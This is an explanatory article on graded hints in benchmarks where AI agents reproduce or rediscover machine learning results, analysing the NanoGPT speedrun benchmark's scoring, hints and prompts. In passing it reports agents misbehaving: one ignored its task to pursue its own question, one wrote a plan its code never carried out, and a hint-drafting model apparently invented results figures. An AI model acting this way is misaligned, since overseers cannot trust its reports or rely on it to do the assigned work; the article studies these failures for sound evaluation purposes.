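# Graded hints in benchmarks of machine learning research reproduction and rediscovery

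## What hint levels are and what they are meant to measure

Graded hints are a way to test AI systems on machine learning research. Test designers pick a result that people have already reached, ask an AI system to reach it too, and vary how much they tell it about the human solution. The information ranges from the goal alone to the full published paper or most of the code. Researchers then compare the scores at each level, hoping to learn whether a system that falls short lacks good ideas or the skill to carry them out.

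*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes a task taken from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in the least time. The AI system receives a file of Python code that trains the model to a fixed standard of quality in about 45 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors. It must edit the file so that training reaches the same standard sooner. In one version of the task, it gets only the file, the goal and some rules, such as a ban on swapping the data. In another version, it also gets an outline of the changes that competitors made to the file to cut the time to 31.4 minutes. The outline is in pseudocode, program-like text that a computer cannot run. Its main item is a change to how the model keeps track of where each word stands in a text. The original model learned a table of numbers for this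 purpose. The competitors replaced the table with rotary position embeddings, a technique that rotates some of the model's internal vectors by an angle that depends on the word's position.

### Agents, scripts and scores

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model combined with a program, called a scaffold, that lets it write code, run the code and respond to the output. The scaffold controls when the model drafts, runs, debugs or improves a solution. In the fullest version of Zhao and colleagues' scaffold, the model first drafts several altered copies of the starting file. The scaffold runs each copy and has the model summarize the logs. It then has the model either repair a copy that crashed or further improve the fastest copy, and it repeats this until a fixed number of steps runs out. The same model can score differently with a different scaffold, so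 a score measures the two together.

The file in the example is a training script, which contains the model's design, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior), and settings such as how much text the model processes at once. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the script adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The script also tests the model on text kept out of training, to check that it has learned something general. The validation loss is the average, over all tokens in that text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss is better. The speedrun's target is a loss of 3.28, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27 on (geometric) average.

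A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for giving an agent's final product a numerical score. The speedrun score is based on training time. Other benchmarks use accuracy, or the share of a paper's findings that the agent recovers. Most compare the agent's result with a human one, because a training time of 35 minutes is hard to judge without knowing that people achieved 31.4.

Scores also vary by chance. Training usually starts from random parameters, and a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent will behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Researchers therefore repeat runs, and they call each independent repetition with different random choices a seed. A seed can mean either running one finished program again with new random numbers or running the whole agent again, in which case it will write a different program. In *The Implementation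 Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for the second kind of variation, in which one fixed idea can turn into many programs and the evidence about the idea depends on which of them the agent happened to write. In comparisons between hint levels, a seed normally means a fresh run of the whole agent.

### Running, reproducing and rediscovering

An agent can reach a known result with very different amounts of work. The least demanding way is to run existing code, which is what CORE-Bench tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the AI model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. That can be fiddly, since old research code often breaks on new machines, but the agent doesn't have to invent or implement the method.

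Reproduction, as in the speedrun task with pseudocode, means reaching a published result when told at least part of how people obtained it. The agent must turn that description into a working program and a valid experiment.

Rediscovery means reaching a known result, or an equally good one, without being told how people obtained it. Du and Chung (2026) tested agents on this in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*. They gave a group of agents the main research question and experimental setup from each of three recent conference papers, but withheld the findings and switched off web access. One question was whether a program trained to solve box-pushing puzzles forms internal plans, and the agents got the trained program and the puzzle environment to study. The researchers had split each paper's findings into about ten parts beforehand, and they counted how many appeared, with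 evidence, in the agents' final report.

The words "or an equally good one" matter in that definition because benchmarks differ in what they credit. Du and Chung give credit only for findings that match the paper's. The speedrun without hints also credits other solutions, so an agent that never thinks of rotary embeddings but makes training just as fast another way does just as well. Zhao and colleagues therefore call the task "record optimization" without a hint and "record reproduction" with one.

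The literature uses "reproduction" and "replication" inconsistently. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, use "reproduction" for running existing code and "replication" for writing the code from the paper, so their replication is what Zhao and colleagues call reproduction. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) ties reproducibility to the same data, code and conditions, and replicability to new data, and notes that scientific fields use the two terms in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, in *New Changes to Badging Terminology*.

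### How hint levels connect them

Separate benchmarks for rerunning code, reproduction and rediscovery would differ in their tasks as well as in the ability they test. An agent might score worse on the rediscovery benchmark because discovery is hard for it, or because that benchmark involves harder programming.

A hint level is one of several fixed amounts or formats of information about the known result that a benchmark gives the agent. In the speedrun, the starting script, the processors and the target loss stay the same while the hint changes, so a single task can be rediscovery at one level and reproduction at the next. The bottom level is the no-hint condition, in which the agent gets the goal and the starting code but nothing about the known solution. If the benchmark's builders had to remove that solution from a published codebase, the removed part is called the withheld method.

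This comparison gives two quantities. The gain from a hint is the score with the hint minus the score without it. The remaining shortfall is the gap between the score with the fullest hint and the human result. The gain may seem to measure how much lacking the idea lowered the agent's score, and the shortfall how badly the agent implements an idea once it has one. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) state roughly this rule for the hint experiment in *ResearchGym*, saying that a large improvement would point to the choice of hypothesis as the bottleneck and similar performance would point to execution. Formal argument is needed to determine whether the two quantities support this interpretation.

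### Ideas and implementation

Idea generation is choosing what to try. Implementation is turning a chosen idea into working code and a valid experiment within a budget, usually of hours, money or steps. The speedrun's no-hint prompt has instructions for both. The model should first consider ideas, then break them into steps and write pseudocode, then change the code.

ResearchGym has examples of agents going wrong at each. One of its tasks is continual learning, where a model has to learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. Agents proposed methods with names like SACL, CoSiLoRA, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked beneath the names and found one recipe: add small trainable matrices to a model, and penalize changes to whatever mattered for earlier tasks. The instructions left the approach open and encouraged the agents to search the literature, yet they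 kept returning to this template. Better programming would not have widened the search. (A narrow search is not always a bad one, of course. If the template had been the best available, repeating it would have done no harm.)

The opposite failure happened on a reinforcement learning task, in which a program learns to control simulated bodies by trial and error. The agent's hint described the withheld method's core idea, which is to train a second model that generates artificial experience for the program to learn from. The agent restated this idea correctly in its written plan, but its logs show that the generator never produced anything. The store of artificial experience was empty at every checkpoint, so the experiment did not include the method's core idea.

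The border between an idea and a setting is less clear than these cases suggest. "Use rotary embeddings" is an idea, but it leaves dozens of smaller choices open, and some of them determine whether training gets faster. In one speedrun record, the only change was to lower a single number from 30 to 15. That number caps the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. The change could count as either an idea or a setting. If a hint told an agent to lower the cap, the agent would still have to find the value, but if the hint also gave the value, the agent would have almost nothing left to do.

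People care about the distinction because an agent that only implements still needs people to supply directions, though it may make them much faster, while an agent that also chooses the directions could carry research forward alone. Anthropic divides the work of building an advanced model into engineering, such as writing code and running the training, and research, which means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. It considers the objection that choosing problems is the part that counts, and grants that without such judgment its model is a capable assistant but could not drive progress by itself. But it argues that most progress in AI is incremental, so people who hand over everything except direction-setting could each steer far more work than before. On that view, implementation alone is already very useful, and human direction becomes the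 limit on the pace of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research, also lists research replication separately from idea generation and curation.

Benchmarks with hints test only part of what Anthropic means by research, because someone else has already chosen the problem and usually how success is measured. In the speedrun, generating ideas means choosing what to try toward a goal that people have set, and an agent could be excellent at this while having no sense of which goals are worth pursuing.

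### What a hint can carry

A hint combines several kinds of information, and the hints for the 45-minute script contain nearly all of them.

From the hint, an agent learns which idea to use, such as rotary embeddings, and that the idea works. The plain-text version states that the changes together make training converge twice as fast, and the pseudocode ends with lines on what each change is good for. This assurance is easy to overlook and probably valuable. If an agent thinks of rotary embeddings by itself and its first attempt crashes or runs slower, it cannot tell whether the idea or the program is at fault, and it may reasonably drop the idea. An agent that knows the idea worked for other people has a reason to keep debugging.

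The pseudocode also includes design details: split certain vectors into halves, rotate them with sines and cosines in a particular pattern, and delete the old position table. It includes settings too, such as doubling the batch size from 32 to 64 and scaling one part of each layer by 1/√(2 × number of layers), even though its drafting instructions called for high-level logic without implementation details. Finally, a hint can contain code. The longest format, written like a short scientific paper, includes fragments of Python.

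So moving from no hint to pseudocode changes at least four things at once, and a higher score after that step may not come from the idea. Other benchmarks combine these things differently. ResearchGym's hint gives the core idea and leaves out code, settings and implementation details. Even this hint gives the agent some assurance that the idea works, since a task writer is unlikely to supply one that fails. Near the other extreme, Kim and colleagues give their agents the paper with its numerical results deleted, the command that runs the experiment, and the original code with some functions blanked out.

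### The kinds of study

Researchers have made these comparisons in several ways. Zhao and colleagues give the same speedrun tasks with no hint, with each of three hint formats, and with combinations of formats. ResearchGym and *InnovatorBench* (2025) compare runs with and without one hint. In *InnovatorBench*, the hint is the reference solution, so the agent can skip exploration and concentrate on implementing. Kim and colleagues vary the number of missing functions and whether the agent can read the paper. Other studies examine ideas and implementation separately. *Reconstruction* (2026) tests whether language models can work out a paper's idea from its bibliography, with no code to run. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares reviewers' opinions of research ideas before and after someone carried them out, and Ning and colleagues fix the idea and have agents implement it many times.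 The last kind of study concerns contamination, the presence of the known solution in a model's training data. An agent that reaches a published result without hints may be remembering it, even with the web switched off, as in Du and Chung's study.

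## What a difference between hint levels can prove

Whether the gain from a hint really measures missing ideas, and the shortfall poor implementation, is easier to check in symbols.

Put every score on a scale from 0, for no improvement on the starting code, to 1, for the full human improvement. Let q be the chance that an agent without a hint tries an idea as good as the known one. Let r be the share of the human improvement that it secures, on average, when it has such an idea. Let a be the share it gets by other routes, such as adjusting settings. Then:

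no-hint score = qr + (1 − q)a

A hint that fully conveys the idea raises q to 1, so the hinted score is simply r. It follows that:

gain from the hint = r − [qr + (1 − q)a] = (1 − q)(r − a)

remaining shortfall = 1 − r

The shortfall depends on r alone, so people use it as a measure of implementation. The gain is a worse measure of ideas, because it depends on both q and r. If an agent implements the known idea so badly that r is no higher than a, the hint brings no gain, even if the agent would never have thought of the idea by itself.

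### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose q = 0.2, r = 0.4 and a = 0.05. The agent scores 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12 without a hint and 0.40 with one. If it gets no hint but implements good ideas perfectly (r = 1), it scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. With both the hint and perfect implementation, it scores 1.

| | Agent's own ideas | Known idea supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual implementation | 0.12 | 0.40 |
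| Perfect implementation | 0.24 | 1.00 |

If developers supply ideas first, the score rises by 0.28, and perfecting the implementation then adds 0.60. If they perfect the implementation first, the score rises by only 0.12, and supplying ideas then adds 0.76. Whichever repair comes second looks like the bottleneck (the part that holds the score back most), because each repair adds more once the other is in place. Made separately, the two repairs would close 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40 of the total gap of 0.88. The other 0.48, which is (1 − q)(1 − r), closes only when developers make both.

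Hint experiments always use the first order, repairing ideas before implementation, because researchers can give an agent an idea but cannot give it perfect implementation. Giving it finished code would supply the idea too. The joint 0.48 is therefore always counted in the shortfall. Developers who could make only one of the two repairs would gain more from repairing ideas (0.28) than from repairing implementation (0.12), even though a reader who compares 0.28 with the 0.60 shortfall will think implementation is the bigger problem by a factor of two.

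I assumed that a stays at 0.05 as r rises, which is probably too strict, since better implementation should help with lesser ideas as well. If a rose in proportion to r, to 0.125, perfect implementation alone would give 0.30. The steps with implementation improved first would then be 0.18 and 0.70, so which part looks worse would still depend on the order.

*Causal Agent Replay*, a 2026 method for assigning blame to the steps of a failed run, averages over the orders using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each part adds over all the combinations it could join. In the invented example, ideas would get (0.28 + 0.76)/2 = 0.52 and implementation 0.36, so ideas would now be the larger part. This is a reasonable way to divide blame but a poor guide to what to repair next, because no single repair to the current agent would add 0.52.

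How much the order matters depends on how strongly the parts interact. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured this on a system that wrote captions for images. One component listed the objects and activities in the picture, another turned the list into candidate sentences, and a third picked the best sentence. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output by hand, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version. Without corrections, 57.8 percent of captions were satisfactory. Correcting only the word lists raised this to 68.0 percent, only the sentences to 59.3, and only the final choice to 73.6. Making all the corrections together raised it to 86.9. The separate gains sum to 27.5 points and the joint gain was 29.1, so the gains were nearly additive, whereas in the invented example the separate repairs close less than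 half the gap. A hint benchmark cannot show which case applies, because it does not measure perfect implementation without the hint.

Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, assumes that the effects of ideas and execution add up, and reaches the opposite conclusion to the one hint studies tend to favor. Li compared 912 economics papers written by AI with 41 by people, and attributed 71 percent of the quality gap to ideas and 29 percent to execution. Language models trained on publication decisions rated a short summary of each idea, and another model graded the execution of the full paper. The human papers led by 2.23 standard deviations on ideas and 0.90 on execution, and the percentages are each lead's share of the sum. This calculation weights a standard deviation of idea quality the same as one of execution quality, and omits any part of the gap that depends on the two in combination.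 The human papers also all came from leading journals, and the models that rated ideas had learned to predict journal prestige, so some of the gap in ideas may come from how Li chose the papers. The study did not test what the AI system would produce from a human idea.

The two scores in a hint experiment also cannot determine all three unknowns. The hinted score gives r, but a no-hint score of 0.12 could come from an agent that has the idea in 20 percent of runs and averages 0.05 in the rest (q = 0.2, a = 0.05), from one that has it in 30 percent and scores zero in the rest, or from one that never has it and always gets 0.12 another way. These agents would score 0.24, 0.30 and 0.12 if they implemented the idea perfectly whenever they had it and nothing else changed. Telling them apart requires reading the logs and counting how often the idea came up. *EXP-Bench* (2025) relies on logs throughout,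 sorting agents' errors into design, implementation, execution and conclusion. Such counts show where runs go wrong, but not how much the score would rise if one kind of error disappeared.

### What the argument assumes

The formula works only if the hint is correct and sufficient. A wrong hint can lower performance as well as waste time. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, gave programming agents eight variations of a plan over 21,120 runs and found that a subpar plan hurt performance more than no plan. If a hint is correct but incomplete, the agent has to find the missing part, and if it fails, that failure is counted in the shortfall, where it looks like bad implementation.

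The agent also has to follow the hint. Suppose the agent in the invented example ignores it half the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its hinted score is then 0.26, halfway between 0.12 and 0.40, and a researcher who treats that score as r will put the shortfall at 0.74 instead of 0.60. In one case in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent fetched the source paper, acknowledged that its method worked, and then pursued a different question with a model of its own. An idea can also be lost when it is turned into code. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) passed research proposals to a separate program that carried them out, and on one task they could not find the proposed training mechanism in the saved code. A score from such a run is little evidence about the proposal. The obvious remedy is to check the final program for the idea. Reminders may also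 help, since Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan periodically reduced violations and improved success.

A third assumption is that each hint level contains everything in the levels below it. Zhao and colleagues number their pseudocode, text and mini-paper hints 1 to 3, but these are different descriptions of the same change, and the text can omit a detail that the pseudocode includes. A lower score at level 3 than at level 1 is therefore not evidence that extra information does harm. Their combined hints do meet the assumption, since pseudocode plus text contains all of the pseudocode.

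Budgets and prompts have to be equal, but equal hours are not quite enough, because an agent that finds the idea halfway through its run has only half its time left to implement it. Suppose this cuts r from 0.40 to 0.25 for ideas that the agent finds itself. With q at 0.2, the no-hint score only drops from 0.12 to 0.09. With q at 0.8, it drops from 0.33 to 0.21, and the gain from the hint rises from 0.07 to 0.19. Most of that gain would come from the time the hint saves, since the agent usually finds the idea without it.

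The last assumption, that r does not depend on whose idea it is, seems to me the least plausible.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) gave language models part of another model's reasoning on a problem. The models finished correctly nearly 100 percent of the time on problems they could always solve alone, but they struggled to use the help on problems beyond their ability. An agent may likewise do worst with ideas it could not have produced itself, which are the ones a hint is meant to supply.

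Agents may also choose ideas that are easier for them to implement. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a system that learned to generate research ideas from the results of executing them. Over 90 percent of its ideas ran, but training had pushed it toward simple ones, and ideas with longer reasoning ran less often. Two language models interpreted these results differently when asked to choose the next research direction. Claude Opus 4.5 interpreted the high rate as evidence that execution was no longer the problem. GPT-OSS 120B attributed the simple ideas to the system's inability to execute harder ones, and chose to improve execution, as the original researchers had. If agents do choose easier ideas, r is higher for their own ideas than for the human one, and the hinted score understates how well they implement what they choose.

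### Four patterns and their rival explanations

When a hint raises the score sharply, say from 0.1 to 0.9, the agent can implement the idea once it has it. Garikaparthi and colleagues would say the bottleneck is the choice of hypothesis. But the agent may have already known the idea and not thought to use it. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) interprets gains from hints about organizing knowledge as evidence that agents fail to recall a known procedure unprompted. If so, a general instruction to list known techniques might raise the score as much as the hint did. The hint may also have shortened a search that would have succeeded with more time, or supplied settings and code along with the idea.

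The agent may also have good first ideas but respond badly when they fail. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), experts found the agents' initial hypotheses cogent and interesting, and the agents managed the engineering. But when experiments refuted the hypotheses, the agents struggled to find new approaches or abandon failing ones. Changing course is a separate ability from having ideas or implementing them. A hint that points to the right approach at the start reduces the need for this ability, so it could greatly raise the score of an agent whose real weakness is not knowing when to give up on an approach.

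A steep rise to a low score, as in the invented example, suggests that the agent lacks ideas and also implements them poorly. Long tasks can cause poor implementation even when every step is easy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Although the models had all the knowledge and planning they needed, the best of those that answered without reasoning first fell from near-perfect accuracy on the first turn to below 50 percent within 15 turns. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing t steps is pᵗ, which falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99 percent reliability and about 690 at 99.9 percent. A small gain in reliability can therefore raise r a great deal, so a conclusion about implementation drawn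 from one model may not apply to later ones.

An average of r = 0.4 can also come from either an agent that recovers 40 percent of the improvement in every run or one that recovers all of it in two runs out of five and none in the rest. More attempts would help the second agent far more. An insufficient hint could produce the same average, because the agent would gain from the part it received but still lack the rest.

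The formula allows two explanations for a flat line, because (1 − q)(r − a) is zero when q is 1, meaning the agent already had the idea, or when r equals a, meaning the idea was no better than the alternatives. A low flat line is usually taken to mean that the agent cannot execute, and *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) drew this conclusion from puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs.

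In *The Illusion of Thinking*, giving models the algorithm brought no meaningful improvement. Critics suggested that the models had already memorized this famous algorithm, which would make q equal to 1. The researchers repeated the test on a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, and providing the algorithm again did not improve performance.

That answered one rival explanation and left another open. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the required answer format, a full list of moves, which runs to 32,767 moves for 15 disks. Its preliminary tests asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, and several models did this with very high accuracy. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) then found that models never reached the length limit in its own tests, so the limit was not the main constraint there. Sinha and colleagues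 think the models knew the plan but made mistakes while carrying it out. The flat line was compatible with all of these explanations, and researchers needed new experiments to begin to tell them apart.

*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) proposes that if replacing one part of an agent with a perfect version raises the score, that part was a bottleneck. If the score stays the same, the question is unresolved, because a later part may be wasting the improvement. The agent Alzahrani tested has no language model. It estimates the state of a simulated market, generates possible returns and chooses investments. Giving it the true state of the market had no detectable effect, apparently because the generator kept only 29 percent of the difference in average returns between good times and crises. Replacing the generator's output with clean data recovered the lost performance. By the same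 reasoning, an unchanged score after a hint does not show that the agent's own ideas were good enough.

A hint in a different form can sometimes show why an earlier hint failed. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) gave three weaker agents written advice based on what stronger agents had done, and it barely helped. Adding a small library of helper code, with no solved problems in it, sharply improved two of the three. Those two could evidently use the strategy once they had the tools for it, so the written advice had failed mostly because they lacked those tools. The third agent still performed poorly, and the reason remains unclear.

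A fall in score is the strangest pattern, since an agent can always ignore a hint. In the formula, a fall requires r to be lower than a, so the agent must do better with its usual approaches than with the human idea. Zhao and colleagues suggest something like this for one model, DeepSeek-R1, whose attempts at the complex changes in the hints seem to have produced buggy code. A hint can also commit an agent to a harder solution than the one it would have chosen. Suppose the agent has a good idea of its own in 80 percent of runs and scores 0.6 with it, but only 0.4 with the human idea. If a is still 0.05 in the other runs, the agent averages 0.49 without the hint and 0.40 when it follows the hint, even though the hint is correct. *InnovatorBench* attributes the falls it found on data preparation tasks to weak coding and to agents' reliance on copying the reference solution exactly.

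Hints can harm an agent's work in ways that have little to do with ideas or coding skill. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), an agent had to look up six facts in a company database. Without hints, the model sometimes sampled the stored values to check its assumptions, but with well-meant hints it stopped checking and began to write "Active" where the database had "active". Chance could also explain any of the four patterns. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that changing an early step of a run also redraws every random step after it, so even an irrelevant change can seem to have an effect.

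Whether hints appear to help can depend on the metric. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave a GPT-4o-based agent ideas from leading human solutions to seven machine learning competitions. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 100 is the top human entry, the agent's average score fell from 5.4 to 3.5. The decline came from the rainfall prediction task, where the score dropped from 47.5 to 12.3. Without that task, the average rose from −1.6 to 2.1. *MLRC-Bench* also reports how often at least one of several attempts closed 5 percent of the gap to the top human entry, and by that measure the human ideas helped.

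## How the NanoGPT speedrun benchmark builds and scores its hints

Zhao and colleagues published their full prompts and the complete hints for one task. Readers can use these to check whether the speedrun benchmark meets the assumptions behind a hint comparison, such as that the hints are correct and sufficient and that only the hint differs between conditions.

### The competition

The speedrun began with a training script from llm.c, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The script trains a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes 45 minutes to reach a loss of 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and contestants try to reach that loss sooner. According to *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's public code repository, they can change nearly everything about the model and its training, but they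 have to keep the same stream of text, which comes from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The loss varies a little between runs, so anyone who claims a record usually has to submit enough runs to show statistically (p < 0.01) that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

Between May 2024 and January 2025, contestants cut the record from Karpathy's 45 minutes to just under three. The list for that period has 21 records, counting Karpathy's as the first. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025.

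Some of the records introduced new methods. The third, in October 2024, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes with Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of text). Muon rescales the matrix of proposed adjustments for a layer to be about equally strong in every direction, and the model then needs roughly a third less text. As the contestant varunneal notes, developers have since used Muon to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5.

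The twelfth record, in November 2024, came from FlexAttention, a component of the programming library PyTorch. It speeds up custom forms of attention, the operation through which a language model draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. The record script extended attention from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000, and the time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Other records came from changes that involved no new idea about learning, such as spreading Muon's extra calculations over the eight processors (the sixth record) or simply using smaller batches (the 21st).

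### From 21 records to 19 scores

Zhao and colleagues turned each pair of successive records into a task. The agent gets the human script behind the earlier record and has to match the time of the later one. Because every task starts from a human script, a failure on one does not carry over to the next. The 21 records form 20 pairs, but the researchers dropped the pair that ends in the seventh record because its whole gain came from a new version of PyTorch. They classify five of the remaining 19 tasks as concerning embeddings, four the model's architecture, three attention, two the optimizer, two the number format, two settings, and one the division of work between processors.

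The score for a task is the fraction of speedup recovered (FSR):

FSR = (starting time − agent's time) / (starting time − human time)

In the FlexAttention task, training takes 7.2 minutes at the start and 5.03 minutes in the human record, a saving of 2.17 minutes. An agent that cuts the time to 6.0 minutes saves 1.2 minutes, so it scores 1.2/2.17, or about 0.55. If it reached 4.8 minutes, it would score about 1.11, because the score isn't capped at the human result. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the task scores.

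These figures are the contest's published times. For scoring, Zhao and colleagues reran each human script three times on their own machines and got very similar results. They ran the first six scripts with the newer PyTorch because they did not know which version the contestants had used. The task of getting from the sixth record to the eighth is therefore smaller than it looks. The published times fall from 13.1 to 10.8 minutes, but about 1.1 minutes of that drop came from the PyTorch upgrade, which the agents already had.

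Every task has the same weight in the average, although the human savings range from more than 13 minutes down to a few seconds.

| Record | Date | Main change | Minutes | Seconds saved | Change in FSR per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | June 2024 | Rotary embeddings, tuned learning rate | 45 → 31.4 | 816 | 0.001 |
| 3 | October 2024 | Muon | 31.4 → 24.9 | 390 | 0.003 |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention | 7.2 → 5.03 | 130 | 0.008 |
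| 18 | January 2025 | Lower cap on scores | 3.57 → 3.4 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 21 | January 2025 | Smaller batches | 2.992 → 2.933 | 3.5 | 0.28 |

### Timing noise and negative scores

On the last task, a one-second difference changes the score by more than a quarter of the human gain, and differences of that size are easy to produce. After the 21st record, the contest's organizers began timing ten steps that had been untimed and banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds. *Modded-NanoGPT* lists the same record at 2.933 minutes under the old rules and 2.997 under the new ones. That 3.8-second increase is more than the record had originally saved. With a newer version of PyTorch, the time rose again to 3.014 minutes.

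Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by timing human and agent scripts on the same machines, but random variation still affects both the numerator and the denominator of the score. An agent that really saves two seconds on the last task should score 0.56, but a one-second error in the measured human time would change that to 0.44 or 0.79. The search also keeps the fastest of up to 20 scripts, whose measured time will often be low partly by chance.

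Zhao and colleagues describe no equivalent of the contest's significance test for agents' scripts, so a script whose average loss is slightly above the 3.28 target could also pass by luck. In the contest itself, at least two later records, and probably four, turned out to average 3.281, though the organizers let them stand.

An error of one second on the last task changes the 19-task average by only 0.015, so in principle none of this should matter much to the overall score, but the published numbers give some reason to doubt that. Zhao and colleagues' detailed charts give a score for every task except the last, and for many conditions those 18 scores average close to the published overall score. But for o3-mini, an OpenAI model, with all three hints and the most elaborate search procedure, they average 0.27, while the published score is 0.46. With pseudocode alone, the charted scores average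 between 0.27 and 0.32, depending on the search procedure, while the published scores are 0.40 to 0.43.

If the last task explains the first of these gaps, the agent must have scored about 3.9 on it. On the contest's times, that would mean saving 14 seconds where people saved 3.5, which seems unlikely. A score that high is more plausible if the two human scripts ran at nearly the same speed on the researchers' machines, because even a small saving by the agent could then be several times the human one. The charts and the overall scores may also come from different calculations. Either way, the benchmark's highest scores should be read with more caution than their small published error margins suggest.

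The formula also allows negative scores. An agent that slowed the FlexAttention script from 7.2 to 8.0 minutes would get −0.37. But none of the charted task averages is below zero, and many are exactly zero, so a run that found nothing faster probably counted as zero. This would make sense, since the agent can always return the starting script. However, Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1 with hints did worse than it would have by changing nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a floor at zero.

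With a floor at zero, a hint could not lower the score on a task where the agent already scores zero without it, so harm would be visible only on the easier tasks. The floor would also stop noise from canceling out. If an unchanged script on the last task ran one second fast half the time and one second slow the other half, it would score 0.28 on the fast runs and 0 on the slow ones, averaging 0.14 with no improvement.

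### Three descriptions of one change

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted all the hints. People then checked the drafts and edited any that contained errors or irrelevant material. R1 is also one of the models the benchmark tests.

R1 wrote each of the three formats from different inputs. For the pseudocode, it received the contestants' log of changes and a line-by-line diff of the two scripts, and had to keep to high-level logic. For the text, it received the log and both full scripts, and had to explain what had improved, why it helped and which technical problems the contestants had dealt with. For the mini-paper, it received the log, the scripts, and the finished pseudocode and text. It had to include the pseudocode and write something a "competent machine learning engineer can easily implement".

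For the first task, where contestants introduced rotary embeddings, R1 did not follow these instructions exactly. The pseudocode includes a step that splits certain vectors into halves before rotating them, which the mini-paper should contain but leaves out. The mini-paper's appendix, called "Complete Pseudocode", contains a short training loop instead of the earlier hint.

Unlike the pseudocode, the text gives the old and new learning rates, 0.0015 and 0.0018, which set how far each training step adjusts the parameters. It also mentions that contestants removed some trainable parameters from the layers that keep the model's internal numbers in a steady range. But it has no formula for the rotation. The mini-paper repeats the learning rates and adds exact step counts for raising the rate at the start and lowering it at the end. A difference in score between the formats may therefore come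 from the wording, the length or one missing detail.

None of the three hints is quite sufficient either. Rotating a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) by an angle θ takes two formulas:

first new number = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ

second new number = x₂ cos θ − x₁ sin θ

The pseudocode for rotary embeddings gives only the first of the rotated vectors, followed by the step that joins them together. The mini-paper calls a function "rotate" without defining it. A model that already knows rotary embeddings can fill the gap, and most of these models probably can, since the technique was in wide use years before them. A similar gap in a hint about Muon would have been much harder to fill, because Muon was new.

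The human check also missed an error. The text describes the increase in the learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold, when it is 20 percent. An agent that relied on the word "threefold" rather than the numbers would set the rate far too high and might well ruin the training. The mini-paper has a results section with losses for models of 124 and 355 million parameters, although the task trains only the smaller one. R1 may have invented these figures to make the hint look like a paper. They probably do little harm, since an agent doesn't need them to edit the script.

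### A prompt that changes with the hint

The hint appears in the middle of a longer prompt, under a line that introduces it as knowledge to consider when writing code. The rest of the prompt should be the same with and without a hint. Most of it is, including the goal, the list of things the agent may not change, and the summary of earlier failures.

Without a hint, the prompt ends with instructions to plan before changing the code and to begin the answer with the plan. With a hint, it ends with instructions to return only the finished code, so adding a hint both gives the model information and removes the instruction to plan.

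Only the agents without hints were told to plan before coding. If planning helps, this probably makes the gain from a hint look smaller than it is. An agent that plans may break a change into manageable parts and notice a problem before it starts coding. Planning could also hurt, which would make the gain look larger, because a model that has just listed creative ideas may attempt something too ambitious and produce a script that crashes. The effect may be small either way, since R1 and o3-mini reason before they answer even when the prompt doesn't ask for a plan.

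A simple control would have been to run the agents without a hint or the request for a plan, or to add the request to the hinted prompt, but Zhao and colleagues report neither. Comparisons between hint formats don't have this problem because all the hinted conditions share one prompt. The problem remains in the September 2025 version of the paper, which prints the same two prompts and rotary hints as the June version. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings still describes 19 tasks and three hint formats.

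### Five ways to search

An agent can write and run 20 versions of the script in one search, and the scaffold determines which version each new one builds on. Zhao and colleagues compared five procedures, two of which are named after AIDE, an earlier scaffold that their own scaffold extends.

| Procedure | First drafts | New versions per chosen script | Repairs crashed scripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
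| Flat | 20 | none | no |
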